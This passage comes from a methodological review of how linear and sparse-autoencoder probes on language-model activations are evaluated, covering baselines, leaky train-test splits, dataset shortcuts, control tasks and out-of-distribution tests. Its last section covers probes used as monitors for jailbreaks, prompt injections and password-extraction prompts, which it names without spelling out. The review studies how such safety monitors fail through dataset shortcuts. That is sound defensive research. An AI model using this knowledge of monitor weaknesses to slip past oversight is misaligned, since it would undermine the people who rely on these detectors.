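- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, in both the training and the test data.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels, in 11 steps, and tested on unflipped labels. Flipped labels also make validation scores unreliable, so here they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

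SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting, but the rule selected them more often than before, on up to 40 datasets. At the smallest training sizes, this was largely because many probes tied with perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. They repeated these tests and the standard one on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and again found no average gain, though SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets.

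These 50 settings all use the same 113 datasets. They show that the result does not depend on one training size or class balance, but they do not add probing tasks.

### Eight shifted test sets

The test on unfamiliar data was much narrower, with eight test sets of only 300 examples each. Three sets were in another language, three were based on historical figures, and the other two were harder versions of a grammar task and an entailment task. Logistic regression on raw activations often did better than the SAE probe.

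This is weaker evidence than the main comparison. With eight datasets, a sign test reaches the 5% level only if all eight results go the same way, and "often" leaves room for exceptions. The eight datasets also fall into about three families. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE with a lower L0 than in their main tests because public descriptions of its latents were available, but they had found that a lower L0 makes worse probes. The small test sets also add noise. If half of the 300 examples are positive, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.026.

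The explanation of one failure is more convincing than the overall count. The "living room" latent detected the English phrase almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it was not active on the French phrase at all. A probe that relies on such a latent cannot transfer to French, however well the training set represents English.

They also tested whether irrelevant latents had caused the failures. For each of three tasks, they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and did not help on the third. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so removing irrelevant latents could not have repaired these probes.

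### A favourable dataset or a weak baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues offer two explanations for why they could not reproduce the slight advantage that Bricken and colleagues found. The bioweapons data might be one of the few datasets on which SAE probes do better, but Kantamneni's team could not check this because they did not have the data. Alternatively, the earlier baseline might have been too weak.

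The second explanation is that max-pooling suits latents better than raw activations. A high value for a latent means that its concept appears somewhere in the text, but a single coordinate of the raw activations usually has no such meaning. Taking the maximum of each coordinate separately combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that describes none of them.

As a better baseline, Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention-pooled probe on the raw activations. It learns two vectors, *q* and *v*. If *x_t* is the activation vector at token *t*, the probe's score is

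Σ_t *a_t* (*v* · *x_t*), where *a_t* = e^(*q* · *x_t*) / Σ_s e^(*q* · *x_s*)

The vector *v* measures the property at each token, as an ordinary probe would. The vector *q* determines how much weight each token gets, and the weights add up to 1, so the probe can learn to put most of the weight on the few tokens that matter.

They then counted how often SAE probes won. The percentages are theirs, and the exact binomial intervals treat the datasets as independent.

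| Comparison | SAE wins | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probe on the last token against baseline on the last token | 1 of 46 | 2.2% | 0.1% to 11.5% |
| Max-pooled SAE probe against baseline on the last token | 9 of 46 | 19.6% | 9.4% to 33.9% |
| Best of last-token and pooled probes on both sides | 4 of 46 | 8.7% | 2.4% to 20.8% |

Kantamneni and colleagues describe this experiment as covering 60 random datasets, but they list results for only 46, and 46 is the only denominator up to 60 that gives all three percentages. The listed AUROCs reproduce the three counts if a win means a lead of more than 0.005, a threshold the paper does not state. If any lead counted as a win, max-pooled probes on the SAE with the higher L0 would beat the last-token baseline on 11 of the 46 datasets instead of 9.

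The 2.2% figure is for SAE probes on the last token, but Bricken and colleagues used max-pooling. A researcher who compared a max-pooled SAE probe with a last-token baseline on one random dataset from this list would find the SAE probe better about one time in five. This makes the first explanation more plausible, since a researcher could easily pick a favourable dataset by chance.

The number of wins also depends on the baseline. Adding the attention-pooled probe to the baselines eliminated six of the nine wins for max-pooled SAE probes. One new win appeared because the comparison now also included last-token SAE probes. Only seven datasets changed outcome, and an exact test gives p = 0.125 for the drop from nine wins to four, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

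It is less clear that the weak baseline explains the original result. Bricken and colleagues report that max-pooling also improved the raw-activation probes on their synthetic sets, so pooling did not handicap the baseline on those data. They suggested trying an attention-pooled probe, which might still have beaten both, but it is unknown whether it would have done so on the bioweapons prompts.

A win rate also doesn't distinguish ties from losses. In the last comparison of the table, the baselines lead by more than 0.005 on 16 datasets, the SAE probes lead by that much on 4, and the difference is smaller on the other 26. Plain logistic regression scores at least 0.995 on 19 of the 46 datasets, so no probe could beat it by more than 0.005 on those. SAE probes can therefore have a win rate of 8.7% and still be nearly as good as the baselines most of the time.

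Average differences give a fuller picture. The following figures come from the same 46 datasets, using the SAE with the higher L0, with 95% intervals based on the variation between datasets:

- On the last token, SAE probes trail logistic regression by 0.015 on average (0.010 to 0.021).
- Max-pooled SAE probes trail last-token logistic regression by 0.010 (from a deficit of 0.022 to a lead of 0.002).
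- Max-pooled SAE probes trail attention-pooled probes by 0.016 (0.006 to 0.025).

Even in the comparison where SAE probes won most often, their average was no better than the simple baseline's. Max-pooling helped on some tasks, such as recognising happiness in tweets (0.853 against 0.787), and hurt on others, such as detecting whether one sentence is neutral towards another (0.742 against 0.856). The difference between the two probes varied more across datasets in this comparison (standard deviation 0.040) than when both used the last token (0.018).

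### Three datasets and four tasks at OpenAI

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reached a conclusion more favourable to SAE probes. Working at OpenAI, they used activations from a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million latents. Their four tasks came from three datasets. Two used the same 2,610 passages, which experts had labelled for harassment and for violence. The third was to recognise wrong answers to difficult factual questions, and the fourth was to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

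Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat ordinary probes on raw activations, except on film reviews when training data were scarce. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token already contains most of the information about sentiment, so pooling mostly adds noise. An SAE probe on the last token alone did better on these reviews, which supports their explanation. They also found that max-pooling the raw activations made the ordinary probes worse, as Kantamneni and colleagues had argued it would.

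The baselines they describe use the last token, or a maximum or average over tokens, and none learns which tokens matter. But they did test another way to strengthen a raw-activation probe, called "prompted probing". The researcher adds a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trains the probe on the activations at the end of the question. This forces the network to gather the relevant information in one place. Prompted probes matched SAE probes when training data were plentiful and generally did better when data were scarce. Combining the two methods gave no substantial further gain.

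The choice between prompted probing and SAE probes thus depends partly on the computation available. Prompted probing requires running the network again for each passage, while an SAE probe uses activations that the network has already computed. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when that extra computation is unavailable and someone has the resources to train the SAE. This recommendation is narrower than "SAE probes are better", and results from four tasks can support it only for similar tasks.

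They tested unfamiliar data only on the moderation passages. For both harassment and violence, they trained on English and tested on other languages, and trained on one conversation format and tested on another. In two of these four cases, SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes with the same score on familiar data. The exact 95% confidence interval for two out of four is 7% to 93%, and even that is too narrow because all four cases share one set of passages. Prompted probes matched or beat ordinary probes in all four cases.

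Tillman and Mossing count Bricken and colleagues among those who found that SAE probes generalise poorly. The result on the human set fits that description, but on the translated set the SAE probe had the larger advantage. Results conflict even among language shifts. SAE probes did better on the translated bioweapons prompts, failed on the French "living room" and did poorly on non-English moderation passages. The studies differed in task, model and SAE as well as data, so the conflict cannot be traced to any one of them.

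Two other studies from 2025 show the same split. According to Tillman and Mossing, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found little or no benefit from SAE probes unless they used max-pooling, but found attention-based probes helpful. Gallifant and colleagues reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues write that the SAE probes in that study pooled over all tokens and used every latent, reduced to active or inactive, but the baseline probes read only a single token. When they reduced latents the same way in their own pooled experiments, the SAE probes did worse.

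### Synthetic activations with known features

All these comparisons depend on datasets whose labels may be wrong or may not match any concept in the network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by generating the activations themselves. Their standard benchmark has 16,384 artificial features, each a known direction in a 768-dimensional space. Every activation vector is a weighted sum of the few active features plus a constant, so the correct labels are known exactly.

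Logistic regression on the activations had a mean F1 of 0.974 over the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that the classifier flags).

The gap of roughly 0.09 does not measure the difference that Kantamneni and colleagues studied. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the feature whose direction it most resembled, and counted the feature as present whenever the latent was active. Neither step used labels. An SAE probe uses labels to choose and weight up to 128 latents, which could make up for some of the errors of individual latents.

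Every feature in the benchmark is a linear direction by construction, which is the assumption behind SAEs, so imperfect latents cannot be blamed on mislabelled data or on concepts that the network represents in some other way. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features by design, because a real network probably has more features than any SAE has latents. All the features come from one generating procedure, so they are not thousands of independent probing tasks.

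### What breadth and better baselines settled

Testing on many datasets settled the general claim for last-token probes. The average deficit of SAE probes was 0.015, and it varied so little between datasets that about nine would typically have been enough for a 95% interval to exclude zero. The comparison between max-pooled SAE probes and attention-pooled probes varies more and would have needed about 18. One or four tasks were too few to establish these average differences, and 113 datasets were more than necessary, but the larger number was useful for estimating how often exceptions occur.

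More datasets could not have corrected a weak baseline. If every max-pooled SAE probe is compared with a probe that uses only the last token, the result on each dataset combines the effect of the SAE with the effect of pooling. Adding datasets makes the estimate of that combined effect more precise. Separating the two effects required a new baseline, and most of the apparent wins disappeared when it was used.

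The improved comparison is still somewhat uneven, because the raw-activation probe learned how to weight the tokens while the SAE probe used a fixed maximum. An SAE probe with learned weights might close part of the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves argue that researchers should put equal effort into improving both sides.

The studies also differ in ways that the number of datasets cannot average out:

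| Study | Model | SAE | SAE probe reads | Strongest raw-activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | An 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet | Trained with extra biology text | Maximum over tokens | Last token or maximum |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, main tests | Gemma-2-9B, repeated on Llama-3.1-8B | Public, general-purpose | Last token | Best of five methods, last token |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, pooled tests | Gemma-2-9B | Public, general-purpose | Last token or maximum | Attention-pooled |
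| Tillman and Mossing | A version of GPT-4o | Adapted to chat, not to the tasks | Last token or maximum | Prompted |

The intervals above apply to other datasets with the same model and the same SAEs. For a claim about language models in general, the models are also a sample, and the broadest study includes two models. Treating those two as the whole population is the same fixed-effect error as treating a sample of words as the whole language.

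The choice of SAE could matter as much as the choice of model. Bricken and colleagues found that adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved their probes on every test set except the human one. Neither Kantamneni and colleagues nor Tillman and Mossing adapted an SAE to the probing task, so the bioweapons result may reflect a real benefit of specialised SAEs that those two comparisons could not detect. Newer SAE designs might also help, but the evidence is weak. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and found a slight upward trend with publication date that was not statistically significant.

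Raw activations with learned pooling are a good starting point for anyone choosing a probe today, since they need no SAE and did better on average. It is much less clear whether SAE probes perform better or worse on unfamiliar data. Answering that would require tests on many tasks with the same model that vary the type of SAE and the pooling method separately.

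## What a test on held-out data from the same source covers

For a same-source test, researchers usually split a dataset at random into a training set and a test set. The two sets contain different examples but are otherwise alike. Any feature that all the examples share is present in both sets, and a cue that predicts the label in one set also predicts it in the other.

| What a random split holds constant | What a probe could do without lowering its score |
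|---|---|
| Source | Recognise the website a text came from, if one site supplied most of the positives |
| Format | Depend on a prompt template that every example uses |
| Topic | Recognise true statements about cities but no others |
| Labelling rule | Learn one team's definition of harassment, which other teams would reject |
| Label errors | Learn the annotators' regular mistakes and gain points by repeating them |

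A good score shows that a probe can predict the label from the activations for further examples produced in the same way. The score can also be precise. For example, an accuracy of 90% on 2,000 test examples has a 95% interval of about ±1.3 percentage points. But accuracy can vary far more from one dataset to another. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of probes on 29 datasets, reported a standard deviation in accuracy of about 0.01 between random parts of the data and 0.25 to 0.30 between datasets that the probe had not seen in training.

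Features that never vary within a dataset can also cause problems. In the LessWrong forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks (2024) examined the exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. In every case he checked, a linear probe could read the XOR from a language model's activations, even when the model had no obvious use for it.

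If a training set contains no negated statements, "this statement is true" and "this statement is either true or negated, but not both" (the XOR of truth and negation) have the same value for every example, so a probe may learn a mixture of the two. They have opposite values on negated statements. Marks calculated that if both were equally prominent in the activations, the probe's accuracy on negated statements would fall to 50%. His probes for truth transferred poorly from plain to negated statements but well from statements that began with "Alice:" to statements that began with "Bob:". The problem is therefore less general than the calculation implies, perhaps because simple features are more prominent than their XORs.

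### When the source gives away the label

Mixing sources can easily create a shortcut by accident. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 texts, half of them positive, from two websites.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 450 | 50 |
| Source B | 50 | 450 |

A probe that detects only the source gives every text from A the same high score and every text from B the same low score. It classifies 900 of the 1,000 texts correctly, an accuracy of 90%. To find its AUROC, take a random positive and a random negative:

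- With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the positive comes from A and the negative from B, and the probe orders them correctly.
- With probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, both come from the same source. This is a tie, which counts as half.
- With probability 0.01, the order is wrong.

The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. On new texts whose labels are independent of their source, the same probe has an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5. If the proportions were reversed, its accuracy would be 10%.

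A random split cannot reveal the problem, because both parts have roughly the same proportions. A researcher who has recorded the sources can calculate the AUROC within each source, which here would be 0.5. Each within-source estimate is less precise than the overall AUROC because each source has only 50 examples of its rarer label.

This check is impossible when each class comes from a single source. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines probes for three modes of reasoning, using questions from three datasets. It trains an identical probe to predict which dataset a question came from. If that probe is about as accurate as the one for reasoning mode, the experiment can't show whether the original probe detects reasoning mode or the dataset. The study also uses a linear model to predict activations from source and format, subtracts the predictions, and probes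 the remainder. If that probe performs at chance, the study attributes the original result entirely to format. This inference is too strong if each mode has its own dataset, because the subtraction would also remove any real signal of reasoning mode.

The choice of questions can also create shortcuts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. If a test consists of easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff and questions about later events, "correct" and "before the cutoff" are almost the same label, so a probe could succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The study adds obscure questions from before the cutoff, which the model often gets wrong.

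*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) trained probes to predict the colour of the node labelled A in a diagram. The probes reached 100% accuracy on image patches that contained coloured nodes, but their predictions were based on the colour of the patch, regardless of whether the node was A. The researchers added diagrams with no node A and trained the probes to output "not applicable" for them.

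A more general check is to train a second classifier on the text alone, using features such as its words or length. If the probe does no better than this classifier, its score is no evidence that the network has computed anything beyond those features. *Structured but Silent* (2026) applied this check to 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. On the three properties tested, probes on Llama-3.1-8B scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher than a classifier that used only word counts. This is good evidence against a single-word shortcut, but the probes could still be using cues that word counts miss.

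### Two defects among the 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues found two defects in their own collection by looking at which SAE latents predicted the labels. The first was in a dataset for distinguishing human texts from ChatGPT-3.5 texts. A latent that was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82 on this task. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space.

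The probes read only the last token, which was where the two classes differed in this way. An ordinary probe had the same fault. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. Relying on this cue would raise both classifiers' scores on a same-source test.

The second defect was in CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences labeled as grammatically acceptable or not. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its output differed from the label did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B) classify 1,000 random sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them. In CoLA's original validation, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels.

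The 25% is the rate at which the model judges disagreed with the linguists' labels, which doesn't prove that those labels were wrong. The three models may be stricter about grammar than the linguists, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. The human figure alone is still high enough to matter.

Random label errors lower a probe's score. If 25% of the labels in a balanced dataset were wrong at random, a probe that recognised grammatical sentences perfectly would appear to be 75% accurate. Systematic errors can raise the score, because a probe can learn them from the training set and repeat them on the test set.

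Kantamneni and colleagues also tested classifiers on just the sentences whose labels the judges had rejected. The single latent did best, an SAE probe with 128 latents came second, and logistic regression on raw activations came last. This order is partly due to how they selected the sentences. A classifier that reproduces the original labels is wrong on all of these sentences, so one that learned those labels less well has an advantage.

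### Twins on opposite sides of the split

A random split can also make a score too low. Marks's post used statements from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), his study with Max Tegmark of how language models represent truth. One dataset contains about 1,500 statements that place a city in a country, and another contains their negations. For example, "The city of Chicago is in Madagascar" is false, and its negation, "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", is true.

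Pairing each statement with its negation removes a shortcut. China has many large cities, so the word "China" might otherwise predict that a statement is true. With the negations included, every statement about China has a counterpart with the opposite label, so the word alone doesn't predict the label.

Splitting the pairs between training and test data upsets this balance. Marks trained his probes on 80% of each dataset. If he drew the two samples independently, four out of five test statements had the other statement in their pair in the training set. A probe that has memorized the combinations of city and country, but cannot detect truth, will give each of these test statements the label of its counterpart, which is always wrong. If the probe guesses at random on the remaining fifth, its overall accuracy is 10%.

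Marks found accuracies below 50% when he shuffled the network's weights so that it could no longer do any useful computation. In the comments, he and his readers traced these accuracies to dependence between the training and test data. This can happen without exact twins. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If all five true ones and three false ones go into the training set, "India" is associated with "true" in training, but both statements left for testing are false.

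*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) probes for conflicts between a prompt and what a model has memorised. At one layer, the probe's accuracy was 24% when the train-test split separated pairs and 56% when it kept them together. The paper also warns against using scores from a leaky split to choose a layer.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes two probes whose data was split without keeping pairs of replies together. The first classified single replies, and 74% of its test replies had their opposite-label partner in the training set. Its accuracy was 21.75%, but rose above chance once the split kept pairs together. The second classified the difference between two replies. Each pair supplied this difference twice, the second time with its sign and label reversed, so a probe that had learned one version could easily get the other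 right. This probe scored 84.5%, but the paper no longer treats that figure as reliable.

Duplicates with the same label also raise scores. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a control experiment compared two models that differed only in the random data used to fine-tune them. A probe should have found little difference between them, but its AUROC was close to 1 because nearly identical activation vectors appeared in both the training and test sets.

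The remedy is to split the data by the unit that generated the examples, such as the pair, question or source document, and to check that no unit appears in both the training and test sets. The confidence interval should use the same unit. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions instead of single answers.

For some tasks, the data should be split by word. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), which probes for relations between pairs of words, divides the vocabulary so that training and test pairs share no words. This means discarding every pair with one word from each part of the vocabulary. If words were paired at random, an 80/20 split of the vocabulary would discard 32% of the pairs.

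### A neuron with several apparent meanings

Even with a clean split between training and test data, a single dataset covers only a small part of language. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied a language model that Google released in 2018. They examined single neurons in BERT's last layer rather than training probes. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences that activated it most strongly and looked for what those sentences had in common.

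In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it was most active on historical events, often in sentences that began with a date. In sentences from novels, it was most active when characters took out or handled objects such as documents and business cards. A researcher with only the Quora dataset could have split it at random and found that the neuron was most active on questions about songs in both halves.

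The annotators did not know whether each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Since random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a clear pattern in one dataset was poor evidence that a neuron represented a concept.

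Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT's activations are arranged. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. Within a dataset, the sentences farthest along any direction are therefore often similar to one another, but they come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset.

Some patterns held across datasets. The frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce 1.7% in a single dataset and almost none in all four, so these few stable relationships are probably real.

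A linear classifier could also use BERT's activations to tell most of the four datasets apart. A probe trained on mixed sources can therefore easily learn to recognise the source, which is all the shortcut in the two-website example requires.

### Control tasks test the probe's capacity to memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed another weakness of high scores. A powerful probe might learn the task from its training examples without help from anything the network had computed about it. They tested this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb:

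1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and use it for each occurrence of the word, whatever the context.
2. Train a probe of the same kind on these random tags, using the same activations.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 percentage points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn random tags almost as well. A probe can do well on the random tags only because many of the same words occur in both the training and the test set.

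Two later papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one tag in the control task, which makes the control unusually easy to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.48% on a control task and looked less selective than other probes, although another test had indicated the opposite. It questions the assumption that success on a control task depends only on the probe, because the activations may contain information that helps.

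Control tasks also cannot detect a shortcut in the dataset. If each text in the two-website example gets a random label, no probe can do better than 50% on held-out texts. The probe that detects only the source scores 90% on the real labels, so its selectivity is 40 points. The activations need only encode the source to produce this result, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as showing that activations encode the target property.

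Researchers can design a control for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers insert them elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

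The same control would expose the source shortcut. After the researcher shuffles labels within each source, source A is still 90% positive and source B is still 10% positive. The source-only probe scores 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. Researchers can run this control only for shortcuts they have already thought of.

### Splits that are not random

A researcher can make the test harder by choosing test examples that differ from the training examples. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, tried this in two ways on seven language tasks. One split put the longest sentences, about 10% of the data, in the test set. The other, which they call adversarial, used a random example's nearest neighbours as the test set. This approximately maximised a measure of distance between the training and test sets. They compared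 the results with performance on new samples from similar sources.

Two of the tasks used probes on BERT. The table gives the share of a random guesser's errors that the probe avoided, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect.

| Probing task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
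| Identify which word from a list a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |

If guessing is right half the time on the first task, the fall from 0.808 to 0.450 means accuracy fell from 90% to about 73%. Both harder splits predicted some of the drop on this task but missed most of it. On the second task, they predicted slightly too large a drop. The training sentences came from novels published online and the new samples from Project Gutenberg, which consists mostly of older books, so changes in the language may account for some of the drop.

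The random split overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven tasks, the length split in five, and the adversarial split in four. A hard split is therefore usually a better guide than a random one, but performance on other data can still be lower than on the hard split.

Random splits can also give a higher score to the method that does worse on new text. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one component from a program that labels parts of speech, its score on random splits fell from 0.962 to 0.952, but its score on the new sample rose from 0.927 to 0.930.

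A non-random split only rearranges the examples that a dataset already contains, so it cannot test a format or topic that the dataset lacks. The training and test labels also still follow the same people's labelling rule. In the set of human and AI texts, putting the longest texts in the test set would probably leave the difference in final punctuation intact. Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independent test sets, or several biased splits if researchers cannot obtain those.

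## How tests on unfamiliar data are built and what each one covers

An out-of-distribution test needs examples that differ from the training data in some known way, such as being in French instead of English or coming from a different website. Each such change is called a shift. Researchers use five main designs to get these examples, which vary in how much they change at once and how many independent shifts they sample.

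| Design | What changes | What stays the same | Independent shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the inputs | Wording, spelling or language of existing examples | Subject matter, source and labelling rule | One per kind of alteration |
| Splitting by language, format or topic | The chosen attribute and whatever goes with it | Collection procedure and labelling rule | At most one per group held out |
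| Leaving one dataset out | Everything peculiar to one source | The task, and whatever all the sources share | At most K, for K datasets |
| Leaving a whole category out | One kind of example, such as every jailbreak | The other kinds and the general meaning of the label | At most one per category |
| Training on each dataset and testing on every other | The source, with a single source to learn from | The task, broadly defined | At most K, although there are K(K − 1) scores |

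Adding test examples does not increase the number of datasets or distribution shifts that an evaluation covers. For example, testing a probe on ten thousand French translations would give little idea of how it performs on Korean ones.

### Altering inputs and splitting one dataset

Altering the inputs gives the most control, because every altered example has an original to compare it with. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) alters true and false statements by adding typos and stray punctuation at several intensities, reversing the order of clauses as Yoda does, and machine-translating the statements into French and Spanish. It also negates them, which reverses their truth and therefore their labels. Kantamneni and colleagues also used altered inputs for several of their eight shifted test sets.

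Tests that paraphrase text can change it by very different amounts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) paraphrased answers by putting phrases such as "To be precise" in front of them, and its probe still had an AUROC of 0.926 on new questions. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* reworded the questions themselves, and AUROC fell from almost 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Neither result supports a general statement about paraphrases, and the type of paraphrase may not explain the whole difference between them, because the experiments also used different models and labels.

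Splitting a dataset by topic, language or format requires a record of that attribute for every example. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, used 25,492 arguments about eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. The training and test examples came from the same topics in the in-topic setup and from different topics in the cross-topic setup. The researchers divided the data in three ways for each setup and trained linear probes on eight older language models for four tasks.

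The effect of changing the topic depended on the task. Averaged over the models, the F1 score fell by 0.5 points for parts of speech, 1.2 for grammatical relations between words, 4.5 for names of people, places and organisations, and 11.0 for the stance of an argument (for, against or neutral). New topics bring new names, which partly explains the difference. In the cross-topic setup, 49% of the names in the test data had not appeared in training, compared with 35% in the in-topic setup.

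Testing on new topics also changed how the models ranked. On the last of these tasks, LLaMA-2, which has 13 billion parameters, scored 66.8 in-topic, 12 points more than ALBERT, which has 12 million. On new topics, LLaMA-2 scored 44.2 and ALBERT 45.9.

All the arguments came from one collection, which limits what the split can cover. The same rule defined "for" and "against" on every topic, and the three divisions of the eight topics are overlapping samples of one kind of shift, a change of topic. (Waldis and colleagues did check their findings on a second dataset.) The moderation splits of Tillman and Mossing have the same limit.

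### Leaving one dataset out

In this design, a researcher trains a probe on every dataset in the collection except one, tests it on that one, and repeats the procedure until each dataset has served as the test set. For datasets D₁ to D_K, which together form the collection D, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, writes the result for dataset i as

LODO_i = Metric(*f*_(D∖D_i), D_i)

where *f*_(D∖D_i) is the probe trained on everything except D_i, and the metric can be accuracy, AUROC or any other score. Researchers in other areas of machine learning already used the procedure. Fomin applied it to probes that detect malicious prompts, where the usual practice was to mix all the datasets and split them at random.

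The collection has 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or other material the model processes) and attempts to extract a secret password. Two password datasets shared a setup, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds of training and testing, or folds.

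For comparison, Fomin ran a five-fold cross-validation, which divides the mixed prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn. For every test prompt, the training data includes many other prompts from the same dataset. The table gives the AUROCs of logistic regression on raw activations from four models and lists each gap in hundredths.

| Model | Cross-validation | One dataset left out | Gap |
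|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The gaps are Fomin's. For the last model, the two AUROCs in the table give 16.9, which is too far from 16.5 for rounding to explain.)

Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on the same source as the test set with one that had never seen that source. Fomin measured their accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B.

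| Dataset | Content | Trained on the same source | Source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Political bias and overridden instructions | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
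| SafeGuard | Manipulated context | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so its 80.2% result has a margin of error of about 7 points, and there may be no gap on that dataset.

#### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time on SAE latents and 89.1% on raw activations, whereas always guessing the largest dataset would have been right 14% of the time. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to know the label. Given the dataset sizes and label proportions in Fomin's paper, a probe that recognised every dataset perfectly and always gave its more common label would be about 90% accurate in cross-validation, even though it could not distinguish malicious from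 benign prompts within any dataset.

It is harder to show that the probes actually did this. Fomin measured how much each SAE latent's weight in the probe depended on particular datasets. If latent j has weight *w_j* in the probe trained on everything, and *w_j*^(−i) in the probe trained without dataset i, its retention is

*r_j* = min over i of *w_j*^(−i) / *w_j*

A latent with a retention near 1 matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. A latent whose weight halves, disappears or changes sign when one dataset is left out probably owes its importance to that dataset. With a retention cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted latents on Llama (28%) were shortcuts of this kind, compared with 44% on Gemma. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share on Llama from 14% to 56%.

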